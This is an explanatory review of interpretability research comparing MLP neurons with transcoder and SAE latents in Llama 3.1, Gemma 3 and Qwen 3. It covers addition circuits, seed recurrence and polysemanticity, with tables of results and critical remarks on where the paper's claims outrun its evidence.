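Researchers can make larger interventions when they already know which neurons matter. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only later converts 14 into February. When they copied the part of the activations that represents the sum into a run on an ordinary addition problem, the model often answered 14.

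The sum depends on 28 of the 14,336 neurons in layer 18. They represent a sum n as a position on several circles,

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

with periods T that include 2, 5 and 10. The circle with period 2 shows whether the sum is odd or even, and the one with period 10 gives its last digit. Each neuron belongs to a group that handles one period. Because the same neurons work on months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers, they might look polysemantic to someone who reads only the text that activates them. In all four cases, however, they perform addition.

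Shabalin and Piotrowski searched a public transcoder with about 131,000 latents for those that write to the same part of the residual stream. They found 87, of which 63 had decoder vectors with a similarity above 0.7 to one of the 28 neurons. They then subtracted the latents' contributions from the layer's output and tested the model on addition:

| Removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
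| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 latents | 30.6% |
| The 63 closely matched latents | 75.2% |
| The other 24 latents | No noticeable change |

The closely matched latents clearly contribute to addition. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the other 24 as artifacts of incomplete training, since removing them alone has no effect. But removing them along with the 63 lowers accuracy from 75.2% to 30.6%, so the 24 seem to matter once the 63 are gone. The paper's main text says neuron features account for the whole drop to 30.6%, which the separate results do not support.

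### Which latents return with a new seed

SAEs trained with different seeds share fewer than half of their latents in some tests, and transcoder latents also vary with the seed. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the seed. They counted a latent as recurring if the other transcoder had a latent whose encoder and decoder similarities to it were both above 0.7.

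| Width | Recurring latents | Neuron features | Latents that are both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

About nine in ten neuron features recur at every width. Among the other latents, the share that recurs falls from 9% in the narrowest transcoder to 1% in the widest. Making the transcoder 32 times wider only about doubles the number of recurring latents.

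In the widest transcoder, about 11,500 of the 22,000 recurring latents do not match any single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that the total of 22,000 is close to the layer's 20,480 signed neurons, but this similarity is misleading.

JumpReLU transcoders are a much larger exception. One with about 262,000 latents had 13,000 neuron features but 67,000 recurring latents, so at least 54,000 recurring latents were not neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain what these latents represent. They write in their abstract that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP layer, but the JumpReLU result contradicts this if stability is measured by recurrence. Most of the 13 public transcoders also use JumpReLU.

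### Where training starts

The random starting vectors help explain why so few of the other latents recur. In TopK transcoders, the encoder vectors of neuron features end up nearly at right angles to their starting directions, while those of other latents have a median similarity of 0.48 to theirs.

A similarity of 0.48 is still compatible with learning, because the starting direction accounts for only 0.48², or 23%, of the vector's squared length. Training was also fairly short, about 490 million tokens, and Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs agree more when trained for longer. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most live latents moved far from their starting directions whether or not they were neuron features.

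In another experiment, Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized each encoder vector to the reading direction of a randomly chosen signed neuron, with a little noise, and set the decoder vectors to zero. After training, 92% of latents had encoder vectors with a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron, compared with 11% after a random start. Training also reached the same loss faster than with a random start and left fewer dead latents. In the version with 32 latents active at a time, most latents still did not meet the stricter definition of a neuron feature, which requires both the encoder and decoder vectors to match at a similarity threshold of 0.6.

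These matches show that very different sets of latents can reconstruct the layer about equally well. They are not evidence that training favors neurons, because the latents mostly stayed near the directions where they started. The neuron features that emerge from a random start are much better evidence of that, because training had to turn their vectors far to reach the neurons' directions.

### Evidence that neurons are still polysemantic

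A latent that copies a neuron also copies any mixture of functions the neuron has. To compare how coherent neurons and latents are, Shabalin and Piotrowski used a sorting test from *Interpretability Evals for Dictionary Learning*, by Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly. A language model is given ten passages that activate one unit (a neuron or latent) and ten that activate another, then classifies a new passage as belonging to one of the two. Random guessing is right half the time. The test doesn't require a written description of each unit, so it avoids the problem of fitting several functions into a single explanation.

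When all the passages came from the units' strongest activations, signed neurons did about as well as transcoder latents. When the passages came from the whole range of activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably more than the latents'. This fits the earlier finding that neurons can look monosemantic in their strongest examples. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) reports that many SAE latents are also interpretable only at high activation strengths.

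A neuron with only a few functions can still score well on the sorting test. If a neuron has two equally common functions, the chance that none of the ten passages shows the function in the new passage is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. With ten equally common functions, the chance is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The lower scores therefore suggest that weaker activations either cover many subjects or have no clear subject, but the test does not show which. Lindsey and colleagues caution that their tests measure only one notion of interpretability.

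Shabalin and Piotrowski also divided the strong activations of each of 50 random neurons into 16 clusters, based on which other neurons were active. A language model could tell two clusters from the same neuron apart 93% of the time. However, distinguishable clusters can still be related, and the clustering method always produces 16 of them.

The contrast is sharper for two-word phrases. In all nine comparisons on the 113 probing datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled, the best single neuron predicted the label better on average than the best single transcoder latent. The transcoders' few wins were consistently on datasets about phrases such as "social security", so Shabalin and Piotrowski built a test with 1,500 phrases. For each phrase, they chose the unit in the first six layers that best detected it, then checked whether the text that activated this unit most strongly contained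 the phrase.

| Units | Phrases found in the strongest example |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B: public transcoder | 75.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B: neurons | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B: Matryoshka transcoder | 21.7% |
| Qwen 3 4B: ordinary TopK transcoder | 2.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B: neurons | 0.6% |

The neurons carry information about the phrases. A probe using only eight neurons from one layer of Gemma reached an average AUC above 0.98. This agrees with what Gurnee and colleagues found for "social security". The two Qwen transcoders detected the phrases about equally well, so the large difference between their match rates reflects their training more than the information in the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model represents the phrases as separate features.

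The third piece of evidence is a single prompt that asks Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 are active on that word:

- Neuron 5039 fires on "red", but also on words such as "transparent", "display" and "visibility".
- Neuron 7405 fires on various colors and on the word "color".
- Neuron 10102 fires on words that sound alike, such as "red", "ted" and "teddy".

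None of the three is a neuron for red. A TopK transcoder has latents whose strongest examples contain only "red", and the decoder vector of one is approximately

0.68 n₅₀₃₉ + 0.38 n₇₄₀₅ + 0.15 n₁₀₁₀₀ + 0.09 n₄₁₃₇

where each n is a neuron's output direction. This combination has a similarity of 0.85 to the latent, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. The last two neurons respond to similar spellings. The transcoder has combined several mixed neurons into one cleaner unit, as the theory of superposition would predict.

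A different public transcoder learned a different solution. Its important latents on this prompt were all neuron features, and the one for neuron 5039 had the same mixture of "red" and "transparent". A transcoder can therefore reproduce a polysemantic neuron instead of separating its functions. Experiments showed that neurons 5039 and 7405 together help the model predict "red". They did not test whether neuron 5039 also affects predictions about transparency, so the only evidence that it has a second function is the text that activates it.

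### Counting latents and counting activations

Ye and colleagues seem to have found that most of a transcoder's latents don't closely match any single neuron. They compared the decoder vectors of the transcoder, which had 16,384 latents, to the neurons in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. For 66% of the latents, no neuron had a similarity above 0.3, and only 3.2% of latents had a match above 0.9.

The main difference is that Ye and colleagues count latents, while Shabalin and Piotrowski base their strongest claims on activations. In the Gemma 3 4B transcoder, about 9% of latents are neuron features, but they produce about 64% of the activations in that layer. The cutoffs also differ. Shabalin and Piotrowski classify a latent with a similarity of 0.8 on both sides as a neuron feature, while Ye and colleagues place it in a middle range, neither aligned nor unaligned, that contains 31% of the latents.

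Counting activations is better for describing what a transcoder does on ordinary text. The number of latents is more relevant to how many different properties it can distinguish, including rare ones, and the unmatched latents are not obviously worse at this. When Ye and colleagues read samples by hand, they found a concept in 28% of the unmatched latents, 32% of the matched pairs, and only 16% of the neurons without a matching latent.

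### From transcoders to SAEs

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two SAEs on the MLP output in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Because an SAE reads and reconstructs the same vector, they compared both the encoder and decoder directions of each latent with the neurons' output directions. At a looser cutoff of 0.5, 4.4% of latents matched a neuron, and these accounted for 19% of the activations. With a new seed, 83% of the matched latents recurred, compared with 1.2% of the rest.

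The same pattern appears in SAEs that reconstruct an MLP layer's output, but two TopK SAEs on one layer are limited evidence for a general claim. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not study SAEs on the residual stream, which most of the earlier tests used. Their main results come from base models and mostly English text, and concern only strong activations. They measured interpretability automatically, without a systematic human evaluation, and tested agreement with the layer mainly through small changes.

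In an SAE that reconstructs neuron activations, a latent that copies a single neuron would have a decoder vector with one dominant entry. Only 4% of the latents in Neel Nanda's SAE were like this, but he counted latents rather than activations, so his figure doesn't measure how much of the SAE's activity came from copied neurons.
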